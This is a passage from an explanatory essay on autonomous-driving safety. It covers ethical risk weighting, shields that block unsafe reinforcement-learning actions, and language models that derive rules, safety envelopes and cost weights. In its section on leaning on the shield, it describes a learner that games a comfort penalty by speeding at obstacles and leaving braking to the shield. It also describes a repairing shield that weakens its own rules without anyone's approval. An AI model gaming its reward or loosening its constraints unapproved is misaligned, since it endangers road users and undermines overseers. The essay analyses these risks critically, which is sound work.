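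Mbrice and colleagues conclude that the raters rewarded self-sacrifice and inaction over saving the most people, and that the system accurately learned this preference. But there were only two raters, both from a college population, and the researchers themselves describe the learned reward as overfitting to noise in the ratings. The experiment is therefore poor evidence of what people in general prefer, but it does show that a company that states a utilitarian principle and then trains on people's preferences may end up with a system that reflects neither.

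### Who settles the weights

Critics object that such a planner settles a moral dispute by tuning weights. Philosophers have argued for centuries about how to balance total welfare against equality, and giving each a weight of 1 does not resolve the argument. Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) joined the discussion with a comment, *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*, in the journal that had published Geisslinger's planner. Tolksdorf and colleagues report the criticism that the planner takes some of its principles out of context and that these principles may directly conflict in certain scenarios, as equality and total risk do in the example of the car and the cyclist.

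IEAI's *Autonomous driving new algorithm distributes risk fairly*, from the Munich ethics institute where Poszler works, argues in reply that ordinary planners already distribute risk, even when no one says so, through everyday decisions such as when to brake and how much distance to keep. In the simulations, the standard planner had no ethical weights and still exposed some people to more risk than others, so removing the weights would not make the software neutral.

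This reply justifies writing the weights down, but it does not give engineers the authority to choose them. Geisslinger and colleagues leave the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a social consensus among all road users. They also want to allow individual choice, which is harder to reconcile with that consensus. They note that passengers have an incentive to ride in cars that protect them whatever the risk to others. If the passenger sets the weights, the cyclist has no say in the resulting risk.

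Gerdes and Thornton hope that costs and constraints will let programmers, regulators and road users discuss priorities openly. The public would need more than a list of weights for this, because changing any one of the exponent γ, the measure of a violation or what counts as "safety" can reverse a decision while the weights stay the same. A company could instead publish what its planner does in a set of standard scenes and how much each weight would have to change to alter the planner's choice. People who have never seen a cost function could then say whether they would accept the extra risk to the cyclist.

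## Shields that block unsafe actions

A planner that adds up weighted costs can give up a little safety whenever it gains enough speed. A shield prevents some of those trades. It uses a model of how the car and its surroundings move to block or replace any action that could lead to breaking a safety rule. The safety guarantee depends only on the rule, the model and the shield, so the software that proposes the actions can be a neural network nobody fully understands.

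*Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) adapted shields to systems that learn. Engineers write the rule in temporal logic and supply a simplified model of the environment, which omits details that don't affect safety but must include everything the real environment might do. A program then treats driving as a game in which the environment moves, then the car moves, and the car loses if it ever breaks the rule. The program computes the winning region, the states from which the car can always obey the rule, whatever the environment does. The shield allows an action only if every state it could lead to is in that region.

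### Working backwards from a crash

Suppose a car approaches a fixed obstacle on a road divided into cells. The car's state is its gap to the obstacle, g, in cells, and its speed, v, which can be 0, 1 or 2. At each step the car changes its speed by at most 1 and then moves forward by its new speed. It crashes if the move is longer than the gap.

The program starts from the crashes and works backwards. It first looks for states in which every action causes a crash and finds only one, g = 0 with v = 2. Even if the car brakes there, its speed is still 1 and it has no room left. The program then looks for states in which every action leads either to a crash or to that state. A car with a gap of 2 can reach that state by choosing speed 2, but it can always choose speed 1 instead, so the search finds nothing new and stops.

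At g = 2 and v = 1, accelerating would take the car to g = 0 with v = 2, so the shield blocks it. At g = 3 and v = 1, accelerating leaves one cell. The car can then brake to speed 1, move through that cell, and brake to 0, so the shield allows it. A one-step check would have allowed both, since neither acceleration causes an immediate crash.

| Gap | Highest speed the shield allows for the next move |
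|---|---|
| 0 cells | 0 |
| 1 or 2 cells | 1 |
| 3 cells or more | 2 |

The program derived these thresholds from the rule "do not crash" and the model, without an engineer choosing them. It could enforce the RSS safe distance in the same way. Alshiekh and colleagues give the example of a 100-litre water tank that must never overflow. Once its valve opens, it has to stay open for at least three seconds, and up to 2 litres flow in each second. The shield therefore blocks the valve from opening when the tank holds more than 93 litres, a number that is not in the rule. The engineer's judgement now goes into writing the model. If the model let the car drop from speed 2 to 0 in one step, the rule "do not crash" would allow speed 2 at a gap of 2.

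Shields can also enforce limits on acceleration and on jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. In *Shielding for Higher-Order Safety*, Cano, Henzinger and Kueffner (2026) prove that a shield may have to remember the last two positions to enforce a limit on acceleration and the last three to enforce a limit on jerk. They computed such shields for a simulated car on a grid. With about 540 by 120 cells, their fastest method took 24 seconds. With a higher top speed and looser limits, none of their methods finished within a minute.

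Adding a comfort rule changes which actions count as safe. Suppose the car may not brake on two steps in a row. If it accelerates at g = 3 and v = 1, it can avoid the obstacle only by braking twice in a row, so the shield now blocks acceleration at that speed unless the gap is at least 4. The shield enforces the comfort rule as strictly as the rule against collisions. If something unexpected appears close ahead, the only action that avoids a crash may be one that the comfort rule forbids. An engineer who wants collision avoidance to take priority has to write that exception into the comfort rule.

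### Before or after the learner's choice

A shield can act before the learner chooses, by giving it a list of safe actions, or afterwards, by replacing an unsafe choice with a safe one. The second method also works with a policy that has finished training. In one version, the learner ranks several actions and the shield carries out the highest-ranked safe one.

Alshiekh and colleagues tested both arrangements on several tasks, including a simulated car that learns to drive clockwise round a block. The car moves 3 pixels per step in a 480-by-480-pixel area, and the rule is to avoid the walls. The program computed each shield in 2 seconds. In their comparison, the shielded car never crashed and learned faster than an unshielded one, which was still crashing at the end of training. The test was simple, and the rule did not cover other traffic.

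### Limits on risk

Now suppose that each attempt to brake fails with probability 0.1, leaving the speed unchanged. A classical shield has to allow for every outcome that is possible in the model, however unlikely. Because the brakes could fail every time, no moving car is certain to avoid the obstacle, so the shield would never let a parked car start moving.

Engineers can avoid this by setting a limit on the probability of a crash. If the car accelerates at g = 3 and v = 1, it has to brake successfully twice. It crashes if the first attempt fails, or if the first succeeds and the second fails, so the risk is 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.19. The table compares the three actions, assuming the car brakes at every later step.

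| Action at g = 3, v = 1 | Risk of a crash |
|---|---|
| Brake | 0.0001 |
| Hold speed | 0.001 |
| Accelerate | 0.19 |

A limit of 0.1 forbids the acceleration and a limit of 0.2 permits it. A commitment to "keep crashes unlikely" does not determine which limit is right.

A risk limit also means little without a time span. *Easy-to-Use Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (Pranger and Könighofer, 2026) describes a tool that requires engineers to state both. Its example limits the risk of reaching an unsafe state within 15 steps to 0.05. At ten steps a second, 15 steps cover 1.5 seconds of driving, and the limit applies again at every decision. If a car took the full 0.05 risk only once every 15 steps, and the risks were independent, it would have about a 97 per cent chance of reaching an unsafe state within 1,000 steps.

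Even a much smaller risk accumulates. An independent risk of 0.001 per step gives

1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

or 63 per cent over 1,000 steps, which is less than two minutes of driving. To keep the total risk over those steps to 0.1, the risk per step has to be about 0.0001. A company could therefore truthfully advertise a limit of one in a thousand for a car that would probably crash on a trip to the shops.

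Sometimes no action meets the limit. At g = 1 and v = 2, for example, the safest action is to brake, which carries a risk of 0.19. If the limit is 0.1, Pranger and Könighofer's shield falls back on the least dangerous action. This is sensible, but it means risk can exceed the stated limit in some states.

### Why no shield can be both safe and fully permissive

Many probabilistic shields evaluate each action separately, comparing its risk with that of the safest action available. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) shows that this approach guarantees nothing about a whole trip. In one of the paper's examples, each step has a risk of 0.1, so the total risk is 0.19 over two steps and 0.271 over three.

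Heck and colleagues also prove that no shield can be ideal for every environment once some risk is acceptable. An ideal shield would keep every policy within the risk limit and never interfere with a policy that already meets it. Classical shields do both when the acceptable risk is zero. For any limit strictly between 0 and 1, Heck and colleagues construct a five-state environment in which no shield can do both.

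Their proof translates easily to driving. Suppose a car takes the left or right road at random, with equal probability. On either road it can drive carefully and never crash, or drive recklessly and always crash. The limit is a 50 per cent chance of a crash per trip. A policy that is reckless on only one road just meets the limit, but a policy that is reckless on both crashes every time. On any one trip, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done on the other road. If it blocks recklessness on either road, it interferes with a policy that is reckless only there and so meets the limit. If it blocks neither, it allows the policy that is reckless on both roads to exceed the limit.

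Heck and colleagues propose several compromises. An optimistic shield assumes that the car would have made the safest choices on the roads it did not take. It never interferes with a safe policy, but it can let an unsafe one through. A pessimistic shield assumes the most dangerous choices. It keeps every policy within the limit, but in their tests it was no more permissive than a classical shield. A saturated shield is as permissive as it can be without becoming unsafe. It could allow recklessness on the left road and forbid it on the right, or the reverse.

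The researchers build their shields by going through recorded decisions one at a time and allowing each if the total risk stays within the limit. The result depends on the order of the recordings. Since the limit does not determine which road gets the allowance, that order could determine which road's residents bear the risk.

They tested the shields on four small simulated tasks. The table shows the results, at a limit of 20 per cent, for a delivery drone whose policy ignored safety.

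| Shield | Chance of reaching a bad state | Share of actions allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24% | all |
| Classical | 0% | 21% |
| Older probabilistic shield | 24% | all |
| New shield, built from recordings | 20% | 66% |
| New shield, built during operation | 16% | 54% |

The older shield had no effect here, and in a power-management task with a limit of 1 per cent, it left the chance of failure at 48 per cent. The new shields kept the risk within their limits, but the one built from recordings let it rise all the way to the limit. For this drone, "at most 20 per cent" was therefore the actual rate of failure rather than a cautious upper bound.

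### Carrying a risk budget from step to step

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) gets closer to the ideal by requiring the learner to provide more information about where its policy will take risks. The shield starts with a budget equal to the acceptable risk for the whole task. With each action, the learner also proposes a budget for each possible next state, and the shield checks that the average of these budgets does not exceed the current budget. In the example of the two roads, the learner could assign a budget of 1 to the left and 0 to the right, which averages 0.5.

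The same method shows what happens to the car with unreliable brakes. Suppose it has a budget of 0.2 for the trip and accelerates at g = 3 and v = 1. At the first braking attempt, the budget has to cover a 0.1 chance of a crash, so the budget b that remains after a success satisfies

0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × b = 0.2,

which gives b = 0.111. After the second success, the same calculation leaves 0.012. If the obstacle then moves away, the car has a budget of 1.2 per cent for the rest of its trip, and the shield blocks another acceleration with a risk of 0.19. A shield that applied a limit of 0.2 afresh at each obstacle would allow it every time, and after five obstacles the chance of a crash would be 65 per cent.

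### When the model is wrong

All these calculations depend on knowing how often the brakes fail. If engineers test the brakes ten times and see no failures, their best single estimate of the failure rate is zero, but brakes that fail one time in ten would pass all ten tests 35 per cent of the time. A shield built on an estimate of zero would allow the acceleration at g = 3 and v = 1 as if it carried no risk.

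Hamel-De le Court and colleagues replace the single estimate with a range. For ten tests without a failure, a 95 per cent confidence interval of the kind they use runs from 0 to 31 per cent. Their shield uses the worst rate in the range, at which the acceleration carries a crash risk of 52 per cent. They prove that if the true probabilities lie within the ranges, every policy that follows the shield stays within the risk limit. Under further assumptions, they prove that the shield permits a policy with nearly as much reward as the best safe one, and that the difference shrinks as the ranges narrow.

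Narrow ranges require a lot of data. If the brakes fail 10 per cent of the time, engineers would need about 12,000 tests before a robust shield with a limit of 0.2 allowed the acceleration, because the acceleration's true risk of 0.19 is so close to the limit. In their experiments, which included two versions of Pacman, the researchers took up to 20,000 samples for each combination of state and action. With too few samples, they sometimes could not build a robust shield.

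With small or moderate numbers of samples, shields built on single estimates often broke the risk limit, while the learner still earned high rewards. The robust shields stayed within the limit. Each result comes from three training runs and 15 evaluation episodes, too few to measure a low failure rate. A system that fails in 10 per cent of episodes would get through 15 without a failure about one time in five. The proof is therefore better evidence for the robust shields than the experiments are, but it covers only the conditions in which engineers collected the data, so data from summer brake tests would not establish a limit on how often brakes fail in winter.

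A classical shield gives no protection outside its model either. In Alshiekh and colleagues' construction, the car automatically wins the game if its surroundings do something the model excludes, so the shield no longer has to keep it safe. If the obstacle in the example is a van that rolls back one cell just as the car accelerates at g = 3, the car ends up at g = 0 with v = 2 and cannot avoid the crash.

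### Learning how safe a manoeuvre is

Some shields don't need a model of how the surroundings move. One kind, the probabilistic logic shield, uses sensor readings and written rules to calculate how likely each action is to be safe, then makes the dangerous ones less likely. It usually checks only one step ahead. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Option Shielding* (Ascari, Tamassia and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of accelerating towards a green light, which may be safe at that moment but leave too little room to stop when the light turns red.

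One approach applies the shield to whole manoeuvres, such as driving to the next junction. The software learns from experience how likely a manoeuvre is to be safe from start to finish. For each way the manoeuvre might go, it multiplies the probabilities that the individual steps are safe, then averages the results. The approach was tested in LogiCity, a simulated city on a grid, where pedestrians occupy the shortest route during school hours.

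On the larger map, the method had 87 per cent fewer safety violations than the same learner without a shield and 83 per cent fewer than one trained with an adjustable penalty. With the one-step shield, the car had few violations but never learned to reach its goal. The shield may not have caused this, because an unshielded learner that chose one step at a time also failed the task. On a smaller map, where the car repeated its previous move 30 per cent of the time, both shielded learners reached the goal, and shielding whole manoeuvres cut violations by 75 per cent compared with the one-step shield. The reductions were larger, up to 99 per cent, when the software had learned about safety in a separate phase beforehand, an advantage that a car learning on the road would not have.

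These shields reduce danger but don't eliminate it. They multiply the learner's probability of choosing each action by the probability that the action is safe, then rescale the results so they add up to 1. Suppose a learner at g = 3 and v = 1 accelerates 90 per cent of the time and brakes 10 per cent of the time. Accelerating is safe with probability 0.81 and braking with probability 0.9999, so the shielded car still accelerates 88 per cent of the time. A shield that blocked every action with more than a 0.1 probability of being unsafe would never let it accelerate there. A company could accurately say that both cars have a safety shield. The LogiCity tests assumed correct rules and perfect sensors, and the researchers name the more realistic CARLA simulator as a next step.

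### Real distances, blind spots and other cars

Real gaps and speeds are not whole numbers, so a shield that works with cells has to round gaps down and speeds up. For example, it treats a gap of 2.9 and a speed of 1.1 as a gap of 2 and a speed of 2. Using finer cells makes the car less overcautious but takes longer to compute.

Hashimoto, Kimura and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Driven Synthesis of Probabilistic Controlled Invariant Sets for Linear MDPs*, bound the rounding error and subtract that bound from the estimated probability of staying safe. They call a set safe if, from every state in it, the car has some way of staying inside for N steps with probability at least 1 − ε, where ε is the allowed risk. They estimate the set from recorded movements, assuming that the movements depend in a simple way on known features. Their guarantee applies to a set chosen in advance. It no longer strictly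 applies if engineers use the same recordings both to find the set and to keep updating it while the car drives, and the researchers describe that version as a practical template.

Poor visibility can make a shield block actions that are actually safe. Suppose the car's sensors cannot distinguish a gap of 2 from a gap of 3. A shield that must never allow a crash can permit only actions that are safe in both cases, so it blocks acceleration at v = 1 even when the gap is really 3. For the same reason, a shielded car slows down near a parked van that might hide a pedestrian, but only if the model includes that possibility. Steven Carr and colleagues extended shields to partly hidden surroundings in 2023.

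Other road users make the model much larger. With 20 possible gaps and 3 speeds, one car has 60 states, and a joint model of five cars has 60⁵, or nearly 800 million. Compositional shields avoid the joint model by giving each car its own shield. Each shield relies on assumptions about the other cars that their shields guarantee. This suits a fleet under one company's control better than a road shared with human drivers, who have no shields. Pranger and Könighofer's tool can treat other people as opponents in the game, so that the guarantee holds whatever they do within the model. But the shield may then become as restrictive as the one that keeps the car parked.

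### Safe but stuck

A shield can also keep a car safe by preventing it from finishing its trip. In the example, the shield allows only a speed of 0 at g = 0, so if the obstacle is a broken-down van, the car waits behind it indefinitely. Most shields enforce only safety properties, which require that something bad never happens, and not liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens.

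*Adaptive GR(1)-Specification Repair for Liveness-Preserving Shielding in Reinforcement Learning* (Georgescu, Goodall and colleagues, 2025) describes a shield that also blocks actions that might leave the system unable to reach its goal. The shield does not make the learner pursue that goal, so a car that stops for no reason still complies.

The shield's rules state separately what the environment is assumed to do and what the system guarantees in return. If the environment breaks an assumption, the software rewrites the rules while the system is running. It first weakens the assumptions to fit what has happened. If no controller could then meet the guarantees, it weakens those too, and computes a new shield.

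One test used a pump in a mine. The pump must run when the water is high, but must stay off when methane is present because running it could cause an explosion. The original rules include the assumption that high water and methane never occur together. When they do, the two requirements contradict each other, and the software repairs the rules so that high water requires the pump to run only when there is no methane.

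| Controller | Reward after the assumption fails | Compliance after the assumption fails |
|---|---|---|
| Learner with a fixed shield | −747 | 0% |
| Learner with the repairing shield | −765 | 100% |
| Fixed controller computed from the repaired rules | −1,018 | 100% |
| Learners trained with constraints instead of a shield | −780 and −691 | 1% |

The systems in all four rows met the original rules in training. The learners trained with constraints had learned to comply only in the conditions they had seen. In a second test, a submarine game, Georgescu and colleagues made oxygen run out twice as fast once it fell to a set level. Their software kept to the rule that the submarine must never run out of oxygen, and gave up only the goals it could no longer guarantee to reach safely.

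The perfect scores measure compliance with the repaired rules. In the mine, those rules no longer require the pump to run whenever the water is high, so the system meets a weaker standard than the one its designers wrote. Letting the pump run despite the methane would also have removed the contradiction. Most people would agree that an explosion is worse than a flood, but on a road the choice might be between crossing a solid line and blocking an ambulance. The repaired rules are readable, so an engineer can find out afterwards which commitment the software weakened, but the change takes effect without anyone's approval.

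### Leaning on the shield

A learner that trains behind a shield may never learn to drive safely without it. Suppose the car is at g = 2 and v = 1, and the learner proposes to accelerate. The shield holds the speed at 1 instead, and the car moves forward safely. If the designers credit the proposal with the reward for what the car actually did, accelerating earns the same reward as holding speed, and the learner has no reason to stop proposing it. If someone later removes the shield, the car accelerates and crashes.

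The designers could instead penalise the learner whenever the shield overrides it. Alshiekh and colleagues warn that the final policy may still contain unsafe actions, so under either arrangement the shield has to stay on after training. The penalty can also make the learner worse at its task. When the team trained a robot to cross a grid while avoiding a moving opponent, only a version without penalties found the best route. If the shield acts first, by removing unsafe actions from the learner's options, the designers don't have to decide what to record. But the learner then never tries those actions, so it can't learn from experience to avoid them.

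The mine-pump tests show how much a trained learner can depend on its shield. After the assumption failed, the repairing shield replaced 19 per cent of the learner's actions and the fixed shield replaced 40 per cent. The unfamiliar conditions caused some of these replacements, so not all of them are evidence of bad habits from training.

The shield blocks unsafe actions even when the reward favors them, but the reward still determines which of the allowed actions the learner chooses. A learner rewarded for speed will drive at speed 2 until the gap falls below 3 cells, because the shield allows it. Any aim that the rule leaves out depends entirely on the reward. If the rule covers only collisions, the car may still pass a cyclist at the smallest distance the model classifies as safe, intimidating the cyclist as much as before.

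The reward can even encourage the learner to leave braking to the shield. Suppose the designers, to keep passengers comfortable, deduct a point each time the learner brakes but nothing when the shield brakes. The learner then scores best by driving at full speed towards every obstacle and waiting for the shield to act. Deducting a point whichever one brakes removes this incentive.

A learner that drives up to the limit the shield allows also makes errors in the model more dangerous. After accelerating at g = 3 and v = 1, the car needs every remaining cell to stop. A cautious driver would rarely be in that position, but a learner rewarded for speed gets there at every obstacle. If the real brakes are slightly weaker than the modelled ones, it crashes. Engineers can reduce the risk by rewarding the learner for keeping an extra cell of gap. The car then usually slows down before the shield intervenes,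 and it has a cell to spare if the brakes are weaker than expected.

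## Language models as translators

Skilled people need a long time to write rules, safety margins, reward functions and the models behind shields. Engineers now give part of this work to language models, programs trained on large amounts of text that answer requests in ordinary language. A language model can list the duties that a traffic code imposes at a crossing, or turn a passenger's complaint into cost weights. A vision-language model, which also accepts images, can identify a wet road ahead.

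### From traffic law to driving requirements

Jian and colleagues had Qwen3-8B, a small language model, derive driving requirements from Chinese traffic law. They split five legal documents into 310 provisions and drew up 227 scenario tags, such as "T-intersection". For each pair of provision and tag, the model output yes or no to indicate whether the provision describes a scenario that includes the tag. The researchers compared these outputs with their own annotations.

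Without help, the model found 95.6 per cent of the correct tags (recall), but only 19.3 per cent of the tags it chose were correct (precision). It tended to add tags for things found on real roads alongside those the provision mentioned. If a provision mentioned traffic lights, for example, the model often added "intersection" or "crosswalk".

These extra tags can stop a rule from applying where it should, because the software applies a rule only in scenes that have all of its tags. For example, a traffic-light rule that is also tagged "intersection" does not apply at a signal halfway along a street. A missing tag makes a rule apply too widely.

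Jian and colleagues left the model unchanged. For each tag, they trained an anchor, a short string of numbers that goes into the model with the question. The table compares this method with others. The F1 score combines recall and precision and is high only when both are high.

| Method | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model without help | 0.956 | 0.193 | 0.304 |
| Retraining on the annotated provisions | 0.390 | 0.873 | 0.441 |
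| Looking up an official list of scenarios | 0.925 | 0.397 | 0.513 |
| Written definition of each tag | 0.918 | 0.715 | 0.764 |
| Trained anchor for each tag | 0.953 | 0.763 | 0.804 |

The anchors did best, but nobody can read them. The written definitions came within 0.04 of their score, and a lawyer could correct those.

The researchers next derived the requirements themselves. They cut 5,897 recorded scenarios into segments and found 896 different combinations of tags. For each combination, the software looked up the provisions that apply, and the model sorted their contents into mandatory and prohibited behaviours, guided by phrases such as "should" and "not allowed". The results scored 0.733 for mandatory and 0.772 for prohibited behaviours against answers written by hand. The best rival methods scored about half as much, at 0.364 and 0.390. (The paper calls the differences relative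 gains of 36.9 and 38.2 per cent, but they are percentage points.) Without help, the same model scored 0.234 and 0.152, although it did well on questions from the driving-licence theory test.

### What word overlap misses

The scores of 0.733 and 0.772 measure how many words the model's answer shares with the reference answer. Suppose the reference is "keep at least 50 metres from the vehicle ahead". An answer that says 5 metres instead of 50 shares eight of the nine words and scores 0.89. The answer "leave a gap of 50 metres or more to the car in front" has the right meaning but shares only three words, so it scores 0.27.

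Jian and colleagues also report BERTScore, which uses a language model's representations to compare meaning and so gives credit for paraphrases. Their method scored 0.590 and 0.695. But *FinNuE* (2025) found that BERTScore largely ignores the size of numbers in financial sentences, and *This is not correct! Negation-aware Evaluation of Language Generation Systems* (2023) cites studies in which the score stayed high when a sentence was negated. A score of 0.772 therefore does not mean that 77 per cent of the prohibitions are right. A count of shared words also weights a missing duty by its length, regardless of what happens to people when a car ignores it.

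Zin, Fungwacharakorn and colleagues (2026), in *Structured Four-Stage Legal Translation*, had people judge the meaning instead. They asked GPT-4.1 to translate twenty rules that German courts have derived from the solid white line into Prolog, a programming language for logical rules. The model got 12 right when given 19 examples, and 15 right when instructed to identify who must do what, describe the scene, and only then write the rule. The two methods differed on only five rules, so this is weak evidence that the second is better.

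Some of the errors would matter on the road. One translation turned a lane for going straight ahead or turning left into a lane for doing both. Both methods mistranslated the only one of the twenty rules that gives a distance in numbers, a ban on stopping within 3 metres of the line. Where a rule required a safe distance, the model tended to write a term such as safe_distance(Vehicle, FrontVehicle) without defining what distance is safe. The term is faithful to the law, which gives no number either, but a controller cannot act on it.

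### From a camera image to a safety envelope

In *VLM-CASE* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a vision-language model assigns four labels to the camera image of the scene in front of the car every 2 seconds: the road surface (dry, wet or snow), the weather, day or night, and the street lighting. A table written by people converts these labels into a friction coefficient μ and a visibility score between 0 and 1. The model does not produce the numbers itself because the researchers consider such models reliable about categories but less so about precise values.

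These two values set a safety envelope, the set of actions the controller may take. The controller chooses from this set 20 times a second. The envelope uses the RSS safe distance but replaces the fixed minimum braking with μg, where g is the acceleration due to gravity, up to the limit of the brakes. The table shows the effect for two cars at 20 m/s in good visibility, with the other values from the earlier brisk setting.

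| Label | μ | Assumed braking | Required gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry | 0.8 | 7.8 m/s² | 13 m |
| Wet | 0.4 | 3.9 m/s² | 41 m |
| Snow | 0.2 | 2.0 m/s² | 98 m |

Poor visibility adds a margin of

(d₀ + τv)(1 − o)^α,

where v is the car's speed, o is the visibility score, and d₀, τ and α are constants. The score is an average, so daylight partly makes up for fog. In the tests, the car kept an average gap of 41 metres in daytime fog and 48 metres on a clear, unlit night. The table's authors had in effect judged the unlit night to be the worse of the two.

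The envelope also limits the combined acceleration from braking and steering to μg, which resolves one of Koopman's objections to RSS. On snow, a bend with a 120-metre radius takes all the available grip at about 15 m/s, so the car has to slow down before the bend.

Yang and colleagues tested the system in the CARLA simulator. In the hardest test, the car ahead braked sharply to a stop on a dry road, on a wet road on a rainy night, or on snow at night. The adaptive car completed all 54 runs. A car with the same envelope fixed at dry-road values completed 81.5 per cent of its runs, but only half of those on snow. A rival system, in which the model sets the speed, headway and cost weights directly, completed 75.9 per cent. It failed by taking bends too fast for the grip, though Yang and colleagues had added its steering controller because the original had none.

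The comparison shows that adapting is better than always assuming a dry road, but nobody tested whether it is safer than always assuming snow, which would make the car very slow. The 54 runs were 18 scenarios driven three times each, so they were not fully independent. Even 54 independent runs without a failure would be compatible with a failure rate of about 5 per cent.

### Whether the guarantee survives

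The paper says a formal safety model, RSS, bounds the car's motion at all times. But the braking assumption in the RSS proof now depends on the language model's label for the road surface. If the language model labels a snowy road as dry, the car may follow at 13 metres when it needs 98.

The model got all four labels right in 42.5 per cent of images before the researchers trained it for the task, and in 98.3 per cent afterwards. After training, it got the road surface right in 99.4 per cent of images. At one image every 2 seconds, it would still mislabel the surface about once every six minutes, if the errors are independent. The test images came from the same simulator as the training images, and the simulated snow had a friction of exactly 0.2, the value in the table. The friction of real snow varies, and the model has no label for ice.

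A correct label can also break the guarantee if it changes suddenly. Suppose the car is following at 13 metres on a dry road when snow begins, and the new label raises the required gap to 98 metres. The envelope permits an action only if the current gap is long enough, so it now permits none, not even braking. Yang and colleagues do not prove that some action is always permitted, and they describe no fallback for when none is. The proper response in RSS cannot guarantee safety either, because the gap is already too short for it.

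The guarantee therefore holds only while the label is right, the table is right for that road, and the gap was already long enough when the label last changed. Koopman's small domains of road conditions also depend on correct recognition. An engineer could make errors less dangerous by switching to a lower friction value at once and back to a higher one only after several images give the same label.

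### A request turned into weights

Some systems let the language model choose the controller settings itself. In one demonstration, GPT-4 set three weights, one each for keeping to the target speed, avoiding jerky acceleration, and keeping turns comfortable.

| Request | Speed | Smooth acceleration | Comfort in turns |
|---|---|---|---|
| A smooth ride, no abrupt braking | 0.25 | 0.45 | 0.30 |
| "Please drive fast" | 0.60 | 0.15 | 0.25 |
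| "I have motion sickness" | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

The numbers look sensible. Only the ratios between weights matter, and the ratio of smooth acceleration to speed rises from 1.8 for the passenger who asked for a smooth ride to 2 for the motion-sick passenger, even though the weight on smooth acceleration itself is lower. But the request gives no reason to choose 0.40 over 0.35 or 0.50. GPT-4 explained its choice by citing a preference for driving slowly, which the passenger had not expressed, and then gave the same target speeds as for the smooth ride.

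*LanguageMPC* (2023) was an early system of this kind. *Enhancing Autonomous Driving Systems with On-Board Deployed Large Language Models* (2025) runs the model on the vehicle and gives the model hints about what each parameter does, for instance that a low limit on sideways acceleration makes cornering gentler.

Martinez-Baselga, Mustafa and Alonso-Mora (2026), in *Language-Driven Cost Optimization for Autonomous Driving*, measured the driving that resulted. Their model, GPT-4o-mini, rates six aims on a scale from 1 to 10. The software divides each rating by the average of all six and multiplies it by a value set by an expert. The model rated collision risk 5 after both "you can drive normally" and "I'm feeling dizzy", but it raised smooth acceleration from 5 to 7 for the dizzy passenger. That passenger's ratings had a higher average, so the weight on collision risk fell from 94 to 86. A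 separate, fixed penalty still applies to paths with a high risk of collision.

The ratings changed as expected, but the driving did not become gentler. In a simulated merge, the car steered faster for the dizzy passenger than in normal driving (0.67 against 0.62 radians per second) and accelerated and braked harder (0.25 against 0.22 m/s²). "Be conservative" produced an average acceleration of 0.28 m/s², the same as "We are very late, please be quick". The paper nevertheless reports that requests for comfort led to gentler driving. Each result comes from a single run in which the car had to fit into traffic, so the differences may be due to chance, but they do not show that the requests worked.

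Before the weights take effect, the passenger reads a description of the change and confirms it. This step can reveal that the model has misunderstood the request, but not that the weights fail to produce the described change. The dizzy passenger would have approved "gentler turns" whether or not the weights produced them.

In another test, the researchers told the model that the car had already merged and that "no immediate collision risk is present". Collision risk was rated 5, as in normal driving, and the resulting weights led to a collision when the car used them before merging. The proposed remedy is to switch descriptions at the right moment, which makes safety depend on whoever or whatever chooses the description.

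### The same request twice

A language model normally picks each word partly at random, so the same request can produce different controller parameters. *Large Language Models in the Loop* (2026), a survey of language models in control systems, therefore treats the parameters as draws from a probability distribution. It also gives an upper bound on the error in the car's command, which is the error in the parameters times a constant that measures how sensitive the controller is. An engineer needs to know the correct parameters to use this bound.

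Martinez-Baselga and colleagues set the randomness to zero, which makes identical conversations much more likely to give identical weights. The result still depended on when each request arrived. A passenger said "I am running super late, be super fast" and then "Keep it safe though, there is a lot of traffic." The target speed was 15 m/s when the second sentence came after the first change had taken effect, and 12 m/s when it came before then, as a correction. They describe the two sets of parameters as similar.

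Evidence from other fields suggests the problem goes beyond randomness. *When Persona Attributes Improve Population Alignment in Large Language Models* (2026) had models score the importance of personal attributes for predicting survey answers, and the rankings agreed only weakly to moderately between runs. In *LLM-Derived Preference Judgments Are Not Self-Consistent*, Ford, Bahk and colleagues (2026) had six models express a person's preferences in dollars. Suppose a model estimates that the person would pay up to $300 for flight A and $400 for flight B, and the tickets cost $200 and $250. B is then the better deal by $50, so the model should also estimate that B's price could rise by $50 before the person became indifferent. The researchers averaged repeated answers and still found large inconsistencies for flights, flats and hotels. If the same holds for driving, the importance given to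 a minute's delay would depend on whether the engineer asks for weights or for a direct comparison.

Automatic checks on the reply catch little of this. *Learning to Probe LLM-Generated Controllers Online with Conformally Regularized Data Sampling* (2026) rejects weights that are negative, infinite or in the wrong format, then runs the controller and scores the result. Weights of 0.90, 0.05 and 0.05 for a motion-sick passenger would pass the format check, so only the score could reveal a problem with them.

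### Rewards written by a model

Language models can also write the reward function for a learning system. *DriveMind* describes one method, Revolve, in which a model writes candidate rewards as code and an evolutionary search keeps those that do best on human-annotated driving examples. A second version feeds summaries of the car's own performance back to the model, which risks reinforcing an initial bias.

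*Leveraging LLMs for reward function design in reinforcement learning control tasks* (2025) found that candidate reward functions vary widely in quality and that the average one fails, so engineers need many attempts to find a good one. Its system also derives the performance measures from the written description of the task. If the model misreads the description, it may make the same mistake in both the reward and the measures, and the faulty reward will pass.

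In other designs the model scores the driving directly. *Are LLMs The Way Forward?* (Anvar, Chen and colleagues, 2025) first tested two small models as drivers on a simulated highway. The instructions put safety first but asked for about 30 m/s when safe. Gemma3-12B avoided collisions in 94 per cent of runs on one highway, at an average of about 20.5 m/s. With the same instructions at a merge, it avoided collisions in 75 per cent of runs and Qwen3-14B in 31 per cent. When the researchers instead used the models' scores as part of a reward, the trained cars were generally slower than cars trained without them. The choice of model therefore affected the driving, although it would not appear in a list of weights.

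### What the passenger meant

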